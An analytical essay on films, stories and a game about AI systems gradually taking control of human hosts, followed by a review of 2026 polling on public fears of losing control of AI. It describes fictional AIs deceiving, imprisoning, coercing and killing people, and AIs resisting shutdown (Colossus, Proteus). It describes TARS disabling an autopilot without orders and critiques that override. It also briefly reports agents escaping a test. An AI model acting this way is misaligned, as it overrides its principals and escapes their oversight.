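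TARS's honesty setting avoids HAL's problem. HAL's designers built it to be accurate, but its superiors then ordered it to conceal something, without telling Bowman or Poole. The makers of TARS expected it to hold things back, and Cooper knows that it does. He can allow for this or change the setting, so he decides how much deception to accept, which Bowman could not do.

Montages Magazine's *Christopher Nolan's Interstellar, plan B* points out that Cooper soon applies TARS's 90% honesty setting to Amelia, whom he teases as an emotional being. Near the black hole, he falsely tells her that the ship can carry them both, then detaches his own shuttle so that she can reach the last planet. As she protests, he reminds her that they had agreed on 90%. When he rebuilds TARS at the end of the film, he raises its honesty only to 95%.

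### The disabled autopilot

TARS does override a human once. As Mann flies the stolen shuttle towards the Endurance, Cooper and Amelia chase him in another craft. Mann doesn't know how to dock and needs the shuttle's autopilot, but TARS has disabled it. Cooper is delighted and asks TARS about its trust setting, which TARS says is evidently lower than Cooper's.

Mann asks the shuttle to dock automatically, and it refuses. He tries by hand, fails to get a proper seal and opens the hatch anyway, which kills him and badly damages the Endurance. The scene resembles HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors for Bowman, although the audience wants Bowman to succeed and Mann to fail. In both scenes, a machine decides that a man shouldn't board a ship, and he tries to get in without its help.

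The scenes differ partly in what the viewer knows. By this time Mann has tried to kill Cooper, and Romilly is dead. TARS also takes away only one function, which doesn't kill Mann. He still has manual control, and Cooper has warned him not to open the hatch. HAL has already killed four people when it leaves Bowman to die.

But TARS apparently disabled the autopilot without being told to, before anyone had exposed Mann. This is hard to reconcile with Nolan's description of the robots as machines that "follow orders perfectly", and with TARS's remark elsewhere in the film that as a robot it has to do whatever the crew tells it. Cooper approves afterwards, but he had no say in the decision. If Mann had been honest and had needed to dock in a hurry with an injured colleague aboard, the same precaution might have killed them both, and the audience would remember TARS as the robot that locked people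 out because it didn't trust them.

*Interstellar* opens with Cooper as a young pilot fighting to control his craft, shouting for more power while a voice on the radio tells him it is shutting everything down. He might be expected to object when TARS later blocks a different pilot, but he just says it was nice work. The scene shows that viewers will accept a machine overruling a person when they trust the machine more. It gives no reason to think they should accept this in general, because the writers made sure TARS was right.

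### A house and a world

In *Demon Seed*, Donald Cammell's 1977 film of a Dean Koontz novel, an AI takes control of a woman's house and then of her body. Alex Harris has built the AI, Proteus IV, which finds a treatment for leukaemia within days of starting work. Proteus asks him for a terminal so that it can study human beings, and asks when he will let it out of its box. He refuses. Proteus then finds an unused terminal in the basement of his house, which he has fitted with automatic doors, shutters and appliances, and where his estranged wife, Susan, still lives.

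Susan doesn't notice Proteus arrive. When it reveals itself, it closes the shutters, locks the doors and cuts off her communications. It sends a visitor away with a fake image of Susan saying she is fine, then kills him when he gets suspicious and comes back. Controlling the doors and telephones gives it the same power over her that HAL had over Bowman, but Proteus also intends to have a child through her so that it can live in a human form.

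Proteus could impregnate Susan by force, but it wants her to love the child, so it first tries to get her to agree. It shows her pictures of distant galaxies, reminds her of her dead daughter, threatens a young girl who is her patient and puts electrodes into her brain. Any agreement she gives after that isn't consent, because Proteus is holding her prisoner and has killed a man in front of her. Like STEM, it sets up the circumstances that lead a person to agree, though far less subtly. Susan gives birth within a month. Proteus destroys itself when its makers decide to shut it down, but the child survives and speaks in Proteus's voice.

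In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent, an AI controls people by threatening to kill them. Charles Forbin builds Colossus to run the American nuclear arsenal. To stop an enemy from tampering with it, he seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences, so nobody can switch it off. The President gives Colossus control of the missiles and proudly announces it on television.

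Colossus almost immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and a Soviet oil town is destroyed before the link is restored. Colossus then makes further demands, which are met. It has agents kill Guardian's designer and puts Forbin under constant surveillance. Forbin gets a little privacy by pretending that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress, so that she can bring him messages. The governments secretly try to disarm the missiles during maintenance, but Colossus has known all along and detonates warheads in their silos.

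Forbin can still walk around, argue and mix himself a drink. Colossus doesn't control his air or lock most of his doors, and it doesn't need to, because it can punish disobedience anywhere on Earth. Bowman could reach HAL's memory with a few tools, but Forbin designed Colossus so that nobody could tamper with it. He meant this to guard against an enemy, but it leaves him with no protection against the machine. At the end, Colossus promises the world peace on its own terms and predicts that people will come to love it, but Forbin says that he never will.

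### Which of these are gradual takeovers

*Demon Seed* fits the definition best. Susan doesn't notice the first stage, when Proteus enters the house. It then takes over the doors, her contact with other people and finally her body. She never accepts Proteus as an aid, but she had been living with the automation that let it in.

*Colossus* also qualifies, though its first step is so large that "gradual" is a stretch. The government knowingly gives Colossus control of its missiles, and the machine uses them to force people to give up everything else. At each later step, the people involved understand quite well what they are losing, but they give way because the alternative is a nuclear explosion.

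*2001* is harder to classify. Bowman and Poole accept HAL's control of the ship, but HAL already has all of that control when they first appear on screen, and turns it against them quite suddenly. On Clarke's account, HAL's false report of a fault could count as a stage they fail to notice, because it sends a man outside and threatens their link to Earth. If the report was a mistake, HAL simply stops cooperating, without having taken control in stages. The film on its own supports this second reading at least as well, so it is probably better to say that *2001* expresses the fear of a gradual takeover without depicting one.

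In *Interstellar*, the fear appears mainly as a joke. TARS overrides a human decision only once, to stop a thief. Cooper keeps giving it orders and is still adjusting its sense of humor in the last few minutes of the film.

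## How the plots are built

A story of gradual takeover has to give the host a good reason to let the machine in, and then explain why he can't get it out. Most do this in some version of seven steps. A person has a *need* that he cannot meet alone. He, or someone acting for him, makes a *bargain* by accepting the machine's help, which brings a real *benefit*. At the *first surrender*, the machine makes a decision or movement that used to be his. Someone then makes a *failed attempt to withdraw*. A *disclosure* reveals what the machine has been doing, and the *ending* settles who is in control.

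| Step | *Upgrade* | *2001* | *Spider-Man 2* | *RoboCop* (2014) | "The Whispering Earring" | "Learning to Be Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Paralysis | A long voyage with most of the crew asleep | A reaction too dangerous to handle | Injuries from a bomb | None given | Ageing and death |
| Bargain | Agrees to the operation | Made before the film starts | Builds and wears the arms | His wife agrees for him | Ignores the earring's warning | His parents' choice, later his own |
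| Benefit | Walks again | HAL runs the ship | Can handle the reaction | Survives | Better decisions | The promise of a billion years |
| First surrender | Lets STEM fight Serk | Made before the film starts | Agrees to a robbery | Software fights for him, unnoticed | Takes advice on major decisions | The switch itself |
| Failed attempt to withdraw | Tries to give up the hunt | The plan to disconnect HAL leads to four deaths | Surgeons try to remove the arms, before the surrender | Asks to die, before the surrender | None | Runs away, then comes back |
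| Disclosure | STEM arranged the attack | A message about the mission, after HAL's defeat | None; a guest raises the danger at the start | To the audience, during training | The wasted brains | The narrator is the jewel |
| Ending | Permanent takeover | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Replacement that nobody notices | Replacement that nobody notices |

Only *Upgrade* has all seven steps in this order. In *Spider-Man 2* and *RoboCop*, the host tries to withdraw early, because the machine soon changes what he wants. In *Upgrade*, STEM mostly leaves Grey's wishes alone, so late in the film he still wants to stop and finds that he can't.

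The earring's wearers never try to take it off. In the comments on *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*, a reader with ADHD and depression proposed wearing it only until they reached modest financial stability. The plan is sensible, but the earring never repeats its advice to remove it, so the reader would have to make that decision alone, after a long time of making none.

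### Carroll's horror plot

The philosopher Noël Carroll (1990), in *The Philosophy of Horror*, found a different set of steps in horror fiction. Contesi (2020), in *Carroll on the Emotion of Horror*, credits his work with providing the foundations for the modern study of horror in art. Carroll's fullest pattern, the *complex discovery plot*, has four parts:

- *Onset*: a monster arrives, and the audience sees it or the damage it does.
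- *Discovery*: a character or group comes to the justified belief that a monster is responsible.
- *Confirmation*: the discoverers have to convince someone else, often an authority such as the police or a town council.
- *Confrontation*: people fight the monster, usually more than once.

Writers can drop any of these parts and still have a story. Carroll lists fourteen of the fifteen possible combinations. The missing one has onset, discovery and confirmation but no fight, and he has already illustrated it with the original *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*.

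*2001* follows the full pattern quite closely, from HAL's report of a fault to Bowman's return to the ship. Confirmation is unusually easy, because Mission Control agrees that HAL has made a mistake. In *Jaws*, by contrast, the town council won't admit there is a shark because the news would frighten off tourists.

*Upgrade* departs from Carroll's pattern at every stage. The monster arrives as a medical treatment, and the host is glad to have it. Cortez investigates the killings, but for most of the film she suspects a man because she doesn't know the chip exists. Grey has two killings to hide, so he can't easily ask anyone to confirm his fears, and the obvious expert to consult is Keen. Carroll mentions horror stories in which the heroes take their evidence to a secret member of the conspiracy, and Keen turns out to be roughly that. In the confrontation, Grey can only attack STEM by stabbing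 his own hand.

Carroll's other main pattern, the *overreacher plot*, is about a scientist or magician who wants forbidden knowledge. He prepares an experiment and justifies it to a doubting friend. The experiment seems to succeed, but then it starts to hurt people, and someone has to destroy the result. *Spider-Man 2* fits this well, though Carroll notes that the overreacher often comes to his senses when the experiment harms people he loves, and the death of Octavius's wife instead makes him more determined to repeat his. In *RoboCop*, a company does the overreaching, and Murphy, who never asked for the experiment, suffers the consequences.

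Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain*, Carroll's detailed example of an overreacher plot, is almost a gradual AI takeover story. Patrick Corey keeps a dead millionaire's brain alive in a tank and tries to communicate with it. The brain learns to control him from a distance and sends him to Los Angeles on its business, while he still believes he is running the experiment. When he finally telephones his colleague Schratt and tells him to stop feeding the brain, Schratt refuses. The novel has the bargain, the surrender and the failed withdrawal, but the mind in the tank is human rather than artificial.

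Neither short story in the table has a fight. "The Whispering Earring" consists mostly of discovery and confirmation, with the visiting sage, Kadmi, as the investigator. "Learning to Be Me" resembles what Carroll calls a pure discovery plot, in which a narrator explains how he found out that a monster existed. Egan's narrator discovers that he is the thing he feared. Personal Anthology's *'Learning to Be Me' by Greg Egan* (2025) asks how you can tell whether you're the backup.

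### Who knows what, and when

The machine nearly always knows about the takeover before the host does. If Grey had known what STEM wanted, he would have refused the operation, and there would be no second stage. Stories differ more in when the audience finds out.

Carroll borrows from crime fiction the distinction between a thriller, in which the audience knows who the culprit is before the characters do, and a mystery, in which it has to work this out with them. *Upgrade* is a mystery about STEM's purpose, though the audience doesn't realize this until late in the film. *2001* becomes a thriller when Kubrick shows HAL reading the astronauts' lips. The audience then knows that HAL knows what they said, but Poole doesn't when he goes outside the ship.

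*RoboCop* tells the audience about the combat software as soon as Norton installs it, but Murphy still believes he makes his own decisions. When he makes an arrest, viewers therefore know more than he does about why he did it. In the pier scene of *Spider-Man 2*, Octavius knows more than the audience, because he hears both sides of a conversation and they hear only one. In *Donovan's Brain*, the reader realizes that the brain is controlling Corey before he does, even though he narrates the story.

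Literary critics distinguish the order in which a story's events happen from the order in which the author tells them. The events of *Upgrade* begin when STEM gains control of Keen and chooses Grey as its host. If Whannell had started there, every early scene would be tense, because the audience would know that the crash was no accident and would want Grey to send Keen away. But the audience could no longer be pleased when STEM offers to help, and the film would lose the shock of revealing why STEM made the offer.

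The plot of Egan's *Learning to Be Me* (reprinted 1995) depends on an ambiguous pronoun. The narrator begins by remembering how, when he was six, his parents told him about a jewel inside his skull, "learning to be me". A reader naturally takes "me" to be the boy's brain, but the jewel would have the same memory and use the same words. The jewel could not have noticed its mistake, because the device that corrected its thoughts worked faster than thought. The reader finds out that the narrator is the jewel only when the narrator does, and the brain never finds out.

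### A game that makes the player the machine

*The Turing Test* (2016), a puzzle game by the British studio Bulkhead Interactive, hides the AI's takeover in the player's controls. The player guides Ava Turing, a scientist on a space station orbiting Jupiter's moon Europa in 2250. The station's AI, Tom, wakes her from cold sleep because the crew on the surface have stopped answering. She finds that they have rearranged their base into a series of puzzle rooms. Tom tells her he needs her because only a human can solve them.

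Bosman's review *The Turing Test* (2017), named after the game, describes how a crew member called Sarah then lures Ava into a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Inside it, Ava learns that she has a chip in her arm, like the rest of the crew, and that Tom has been using it to control her. The crew built the rooms to get her out of his reach for a while. The player also learns that they have been playing as Tom until this point.

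The disclosure works because players expect a game character to go wherever they send her, so Ava's obedience doesn't make them suspicious. Viewers of a film can only learn that they were wrong to trust the machine, whereas players here learn that they have been controlling Ava for hours while thinking they were on her side.

Bosman asks how Tom's manipulation of Ava differs from the player's. Only Tom seems to wrong anyone, since Ava is a real person to him and a fictional one to the player. The discomfort remains, though, because players didn't know whose part they were playing and could not have declined it. Bosman also describes a hidden room where a computer runs a supposed test of whether the player is a robot. The result is always yes, and the computer then shows the same text whichever keys the player presses.

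Tom has a better motive than STEM. The crew have infected themselves with an organism from Europa that repairs DNA and makes them practically immortal. It would do the same for cancers and bacteria, so the authorities on Earth have forbidden the crew to come home, and Tom enforces the order. Their captain gave Tom permission to use lethal force and then killed himself. The crew cut out their chips to escape Tom's influence, and each lost a forearm, which the organism cannot grow back.

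According to NextQuest's games database entry *The Turing Test*, Ava and Sarah start to shut Tom down at the end of the game, and the player takes control of Tom and one of his guns. The player can kill both women, which keeps the organism on Europa, or do nothing and let them finish. Philpott, one of the developers, told Unreal Engine (2016) before the release that the team hoped "to really toy with human conscience". The choice does this fairly well because the argument for shooting has some merit. Ava goes free only if the player, who controls the gun, decides not to use it.

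### How the stories end

*Upgrade* and *Colossus* end in permanent takeover, but in neither does it seem unstoppable from the start. Until the hacker removed the input guard, Grey could refuse STEM permission and Keen could try to switch it off. Forbin could have built Colossus with an off switch. These endings imply that people can regain control up to a point, and that they may pass that point while thinking about something else, as Grey did while thinking about his legs.

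In some of the stories that end in recovery, the recovery depends on something the machine doesn't control. Bowman has the manual airlock and Ava has the Faraday cage. In *Donovan's Brain*, Schratt, who has only pretended to side with the brain, throws himself on the tank and destroys it, but dies doing so. Octavius and Murphy recover through willpower that neither film explains. Their recoveries are moving but offer little evidence about whether a host could get free. Carroll observes that people win most of the final battles in horror fiction, so a recovery may reflect genre convention more than the writers' beliefs about machines.

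When nobody notices the replacement, it is hard to say who could take control back. In Egan's "Learning to Be Me", surgeons destroy the brain, and the jewel that replaces it has no wish to return the body. The narrator of another Egan story with the same device says he had "no qualms whatsoever" about making the switch at eighteen, but he is already the jewel when he says this.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* argues that this kind of ending need not be a loss. On its account, if the wearer's neocortex has wasted away and she still loves her family and runs her life, the information that makes her who she is must now be in the earring. She would then have moved into the earring and would have nothing to regain. The essay argues that showing a loss would require evidence that wearers' values have changed, and that the story contains none.

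A commenter replied that a scientist who understands and predicts an ant doesn't contain a living ant. A model of the wearer might produce all the right behaviour without anyone experiencing her life. The essay's author would presumably answer that a good enough model is more than a prediction, and the story doesn't settle who is right. The essay is less convincing when it calls the horror in Egan's story a failure mode rather than the general outcome. A jewel will say that the operation went well whatever happened, so nobody in the narrator's society could know how rare such failures are.

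*Interstellar* ends with the machine still in service, and Cooper can change its settings whenever he likes. Tilly is also still making recommendations on the last page of "The Perfect Match", but Sai has learned that switching her off doesn't keep her off. Continued service can therefore mean that control was never lost or that people would lose too much by taking it back. To tell which, a reader has to ask what would happen if the host tried to leave.

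In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI companion who outgrows him and leaves to join other AIs. He regains his independence without having asked for it, an ending not on this list.

### Why films supply a schemer

Stories about machines that plot against their makers are older than the computer. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, traces the idea to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which artificial workers rebel against their masters. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Goode argues that such stories have helped to fix in people's minds a narrow choice between technology that serves us and technology that enslaves us. A writer who starts from that choice and wants the AI aid to go wrong will probably make it rebel, because the choice leaves no room for an aid that goes wrong by serving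 too well.

A scheming AI also suits the plot. It has a secret for the writer to reveal, and the characters can fight it, which gives the film a climax. Carroll suggests that stories without a final battle have become rare because action is so highly valued in horror films and novels. A slow loss of judgement has no culprit and no fight. It is also hard to film, because someone who has stopped deciding for himself looks much the same as someone who has made up his mind.

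Some stories are exceptions. HAL may not have planned anything until it saw the astronauts discussing its disconnection, and the computer in *The Terminal Man* has no aims of its own. But audiences tend to remember HAL as a villain, and Goode describes it as turning from a benign assistant into "a murderous psychopath". He still argues that a complicated subject needs evocative stories to draw the public into the debate, even if they distort it. Researchers disagree about whether real AI systems would have to scheme for people to lose control of them.

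### *Upgrade* without the secret plan

Imagining *Upgrade* without STEM's plan is one way to test how much the schemer matters. In this version, an ordinary gang shoots Grey during a robbery, Keen is an honest inventor, and STEM is designed only to carry out its host's wishes and keep him alive.

Most of the film still works with this change. Grey is still paralysed and desperate, so he still accepts the implant. He wants to find his wife's killers, and a chip that serves his wishes would help him look. The fight in Serk's kitchen could stay. An honest Keen would be at least as horrified by the killing and would still try to shut the chip down. Grey would still go to the hacker to save his legs, and she would still remove the safeguard.

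Even the first open override could stay in a version of the plot without the conspiracy. A chip designed to keep Grey alive might well believe that Fisk was coming to kill him, and drive him to Fisk against his will. That scene comes about three-quarters of the way through the film, so the loss of control up to then doesn't depend on the conspiracy.

Without the secret plan, the film would need a different last act, because STEM would have no reason to kill Keen once he stops being a threat, or to break Grey's mind so that it can keep his body. Perhaps Grey would live for years with a protector that overrules him whenever he takes a risk. His agreement to the operation would count for more, so he would also share more of the blame with Keen and the hacker for what followed. The secret plan mainly supplies a culprit and a final twist, and it excuses the audience for having cheered.

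Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring" replaces the culprit with a disturbing discovery and a fault in the wearer. The earring gives honest warning and wants nothing for itself. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* points out that it could easily have lied to Kadmi and stayed out of the vault. The story still needs Kadmi to find the shrunken brains, because without them it would be a list of happy lives, and a reader might not see what there was to worry about. One early reader thought this signal of a dystopia about as subtle as people no longer enjoying classical music. The closing commentary quotes a holy book's advice that "one must never take the shortest path between two points", which puts the fault in the wearer's wish to get there quickly rather than in the earring.

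## What the public fears about losing control

In these stories, the host usually gets something he wants from the machine before anything goes wrong. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works about AI, describes a similar pairing of hopes and fears. It identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear.

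| Hope | Paired fear | A host story that fits |
|---|---|---|
| *Immortality*: a much longer life | *Inhumanity*: losing one's identity | "Learning to Be Me" |
| *Ease*: a life free of work | *Obsolescence*: becoming redundant | "The Whispering Earring" |
| *Gratification*: AI fulfils one's desires | *Alienation*: people become redundant to each other | "The Perfect Match" |
| *Dominance*: power over others | *Uprising*: AI turns against us | *Colossus* |

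All four pairs depend on control. Forbin's government has power over the Soviet Union only while it controls Colossus. When it loses control, Colossus itself becomes the threat.

*Upgrade* fits more than one row because Grey wants his body back, and STEM both turns against him and takes away the self that was supposed to use that body. Machines in most uprising films fight humanity from outside, but in a host story the uprising happens inside one person, so the machine's victory is also the loss of that person's identity.

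In *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, Baker (2024) applies the categories to seven well-known films. She finds a similar combination in *Transcendence* (2014), in which a dying scientist's wife uploads his mind to a computer and the system grows until others have to destroy it. But she also finds all four fears in both *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*, so the categories seem more useful for listing what a story contains than for distinguishing kinds of stories.

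Baker reports that Cave and Dihal's selection included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or counted as classic, and predictions by writers such as Ray Kurzweil. It therefore leans towards stories that sold well in English. The selection is a good guide to what audiences have been offered, but it doesn't show which of these fears they share.

For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a nationally representative sample of just over a thousand British people about the eight hopes and fears. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, made more people excited than concerned. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, worried more people than they excited. When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed, either because companies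 and governments held the power or because technology would take its course regardless.

That survey came out more than three years before ChatGPT. By autumn 2026, pollsters were asking Americans about AI almost every week, usually about dangers that were much more prominent in the news.

### AI acting alone and people misusing it

Headlines about public fear of AI tend to combine at least four worries: that an AI might act on its own, that people might use it to do harm, that it might take jobs, and that it might make decisions about someone's life. In Chin and colleagues' terms, these differ in who sets the goal. A rogue AI sets its own goal, while a criminal sets the goal of the AI he misuses. An employer who uses AI to replace staff or screen applicants may not intend any harm.

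Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, separates the first two directly. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The 19-point gap is much too large to be due to sampling error.

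Quinnipiac let people choose only one fear, so the third of Americans who chose an AI acting alone excludes anyone who worried a great deal about both dangers but chose the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September that covered both. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others, the same order as in the Quinnipiac poll.

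The two can also be hard to tell apart. For most of *Upgrade*, Keen appears to be a rich man using a chip to control a poor one, which matches the more popular answer in Quinnipiac's poll. Only his confession reveals that the AI is acting on its own, which matches the less popular answer. Outside films, an AI that acts on its own has usually come from a company that failed to prevent it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who blames the company for a runaway system could reasonably pick either answer.

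### Whether the summer's news made people more afraid

The September polls followed news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year mostly don't show a rise in concern about AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in mid-March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but the three-point rise is within the margin of error.

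The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly has varied without a clear trend. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in early May, according to YouGov (2026). In October it was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they give little sign that the summer's incidents changed many minds about the pace.

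The large increase in concern came earlier. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives all the results since 2021 for a question asking whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by the following summer. It was still 52% in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

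A general question like Pew's could easily miss a change in what people fear. Someone who feared losing their job in June and rogue agents in September would give the same answer both times. Quinnipiac's question about agents would test this better, but its release includes no earlier result for comparison.

### The same fear at 17% and at 73%

Three polls from that autumn asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, and their results look very different. Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate several risks, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table shows running totals of Politico's answers, starting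 with "almost certain".

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC News, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
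| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | Almost certain | 17% |

These results are compatible, because a person who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. About a third of Americans seem to rate the danger as high, and another third or so take it seriously but don't rate it as high. A headline can truthfully use either 17% or 73%, so the number means little unless readers know which answers respondents could choose from.

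The answer options also affect the results of milder questions. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, with almost nobody undecided. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% were negative and 11% positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it does more harm. People with mixed feelings are counted as pessimists in one survey and as part of the middle group in another.

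### Asking about control directly

In the AP-NORC poll, which used the word "control", about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This measures a priority more than a fear, because someone who thinks AI is safe would presumably also want it to stay under human control. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers.

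In a Russian online poll from 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears that further development of AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, 18% called them definitely justified and 41% rather justified. These add up to 59%, although the article says more than 60%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% couldn't say.

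Older Russians were more worried. Among people over 60, 68% thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, younger people tend to be more worried. In The Pulse of NH, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and AP-NORC also found more concern among the young than among people over 60. The surveys asked different questions, so the countries may not really differ. One possible reason for the contrast is that young Americans are thinking about work when they call AI bad for society, whereas the Russian question left work out.

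Neither AP-NORC nor the Russian pollsters appear to have told people what control meant, so respondents may have had different dangers in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, described *The Terminator* to a reporter as a film in which the robots "came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. Films give people a way to talk about such fears, whether or not they cause them.

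Respondents may also know less about AI than their answers suggest. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 48% right on average, no better than guessing. Daily AI users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Answers about whether AI can escape control probably reflect general trust or distrust more than a view about how the systems work, but this doesn't make people's worries unfounded.

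### Jobs

Theusch himself worried most about his job. He told the reporter he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night, loading and unloading. One person can hold several of these fears at once, and which of them a poll records depends on its questions.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in those two years. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

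Voters also put the economy ahead of a loss of human control when they have to choose, according to a pollster writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026). The post was published in July, before the September warnings, and includes no percentages for this question. The pollster argues that the two worries go together, because workers who fear for their jobs are also asking who will be in charge of what they do. The post's opening example is close to a host story. Some Formula 1 drivers complained in 2026 that AI now helped decide how their engines delivered power at critical moments, so even a driver at the wheel had less control than he wanted.

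A person who loses his income also loses control under Chin and colleagues' definition, because he can no longer reliably reach many of his goals. But stories about human hosts rarely deal with losing an income. Grey, Octavius and Alex Murphy can all do more with the machine than without it, at least at first, and nobody offers an implant to someone the machine has replaced. *Manna* is the main exception, since its workers obey a headset because they fear unemployment.

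### Decisions about a person's life

For the Rutgers survey, researchers asked 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026 where they would let AI make decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% didn't want AI used at all. For hiring, 34% would accept AI as an assistant, compared with 26% for parole.

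Respondents therefore objected much more to AI being in charge than to AI itself. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used one every day. The respondents came from a commercial online panel rather than a random sample, so they may use AI more than other Americans do, even though the researchers weighted the results to match the population. Earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) had similarly found that most respondents wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives and that most were open to letting it help with everyday tasks.

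Worry doesn't seem to keep people from using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about it, compared with 50% of all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, explains that people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them. Grey, who dislikes computers, accepts one in his neck because it is useful.

The Rutgers survey covers decisions that institutions make about people. An applicant whom a computer rejects for a loan may have no way to appeal, but he still knows that he wanted the loan. This resembles HAL's locked door more than Tilly's advice, because the machine limits what he can do without changing what he wants.

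### Being steered

The ABC News poll comes closest to measuring the fear in the host stories. In it, 62% of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That was nearly as large as the share who saw a high risk of job losses, and nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed, and adults under 50 were more worried than average, at 67%.

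The wording describes dependence, which fits the earring's wearers, whose judgement wastes away, and Sai, who has to stop himself from reaching for his phone when someone asks for his mother's number. It doesn't describe STEM, which overrules Grey while he can still decide for himself, or RoboCop's software, which makes Murphy believe that its decisions are his. A respondent who had never imagined either kind of control could still rate the risk as high after watching a teenager ask a chatbot what to wear.

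Other surveys have found parts of the same fear. Pew found in 2025 that far more Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively than to improve it, and the same was true of their ability to form meaningful relationships. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, reported by the Greek news site Liberal.gr, two in three worried that people would give up real relationships for AI companions. This worry is almost the same as Cave and Dihal's fear of alienation. A respondent to the AP-NORC poll, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, worried that AI could make people lazy by giving them information they would otherwise have to look for.

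Polling also captures the fear of losing one's identity. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Almost the same share, 65.9%, agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. Cave and Dihal's pairing of hope and fear therefore appears in public opinion as well as in fiction, and since both shares are well over half, many people must hold both.

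People seem less worried about themselves than about everyone else. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them. The question about decisions referred to "people", so it doesn't measure how many respondents thought they were losing the ability themselves. Some respondents may be right that they are at less risk than others, but that can't be true of everyone.

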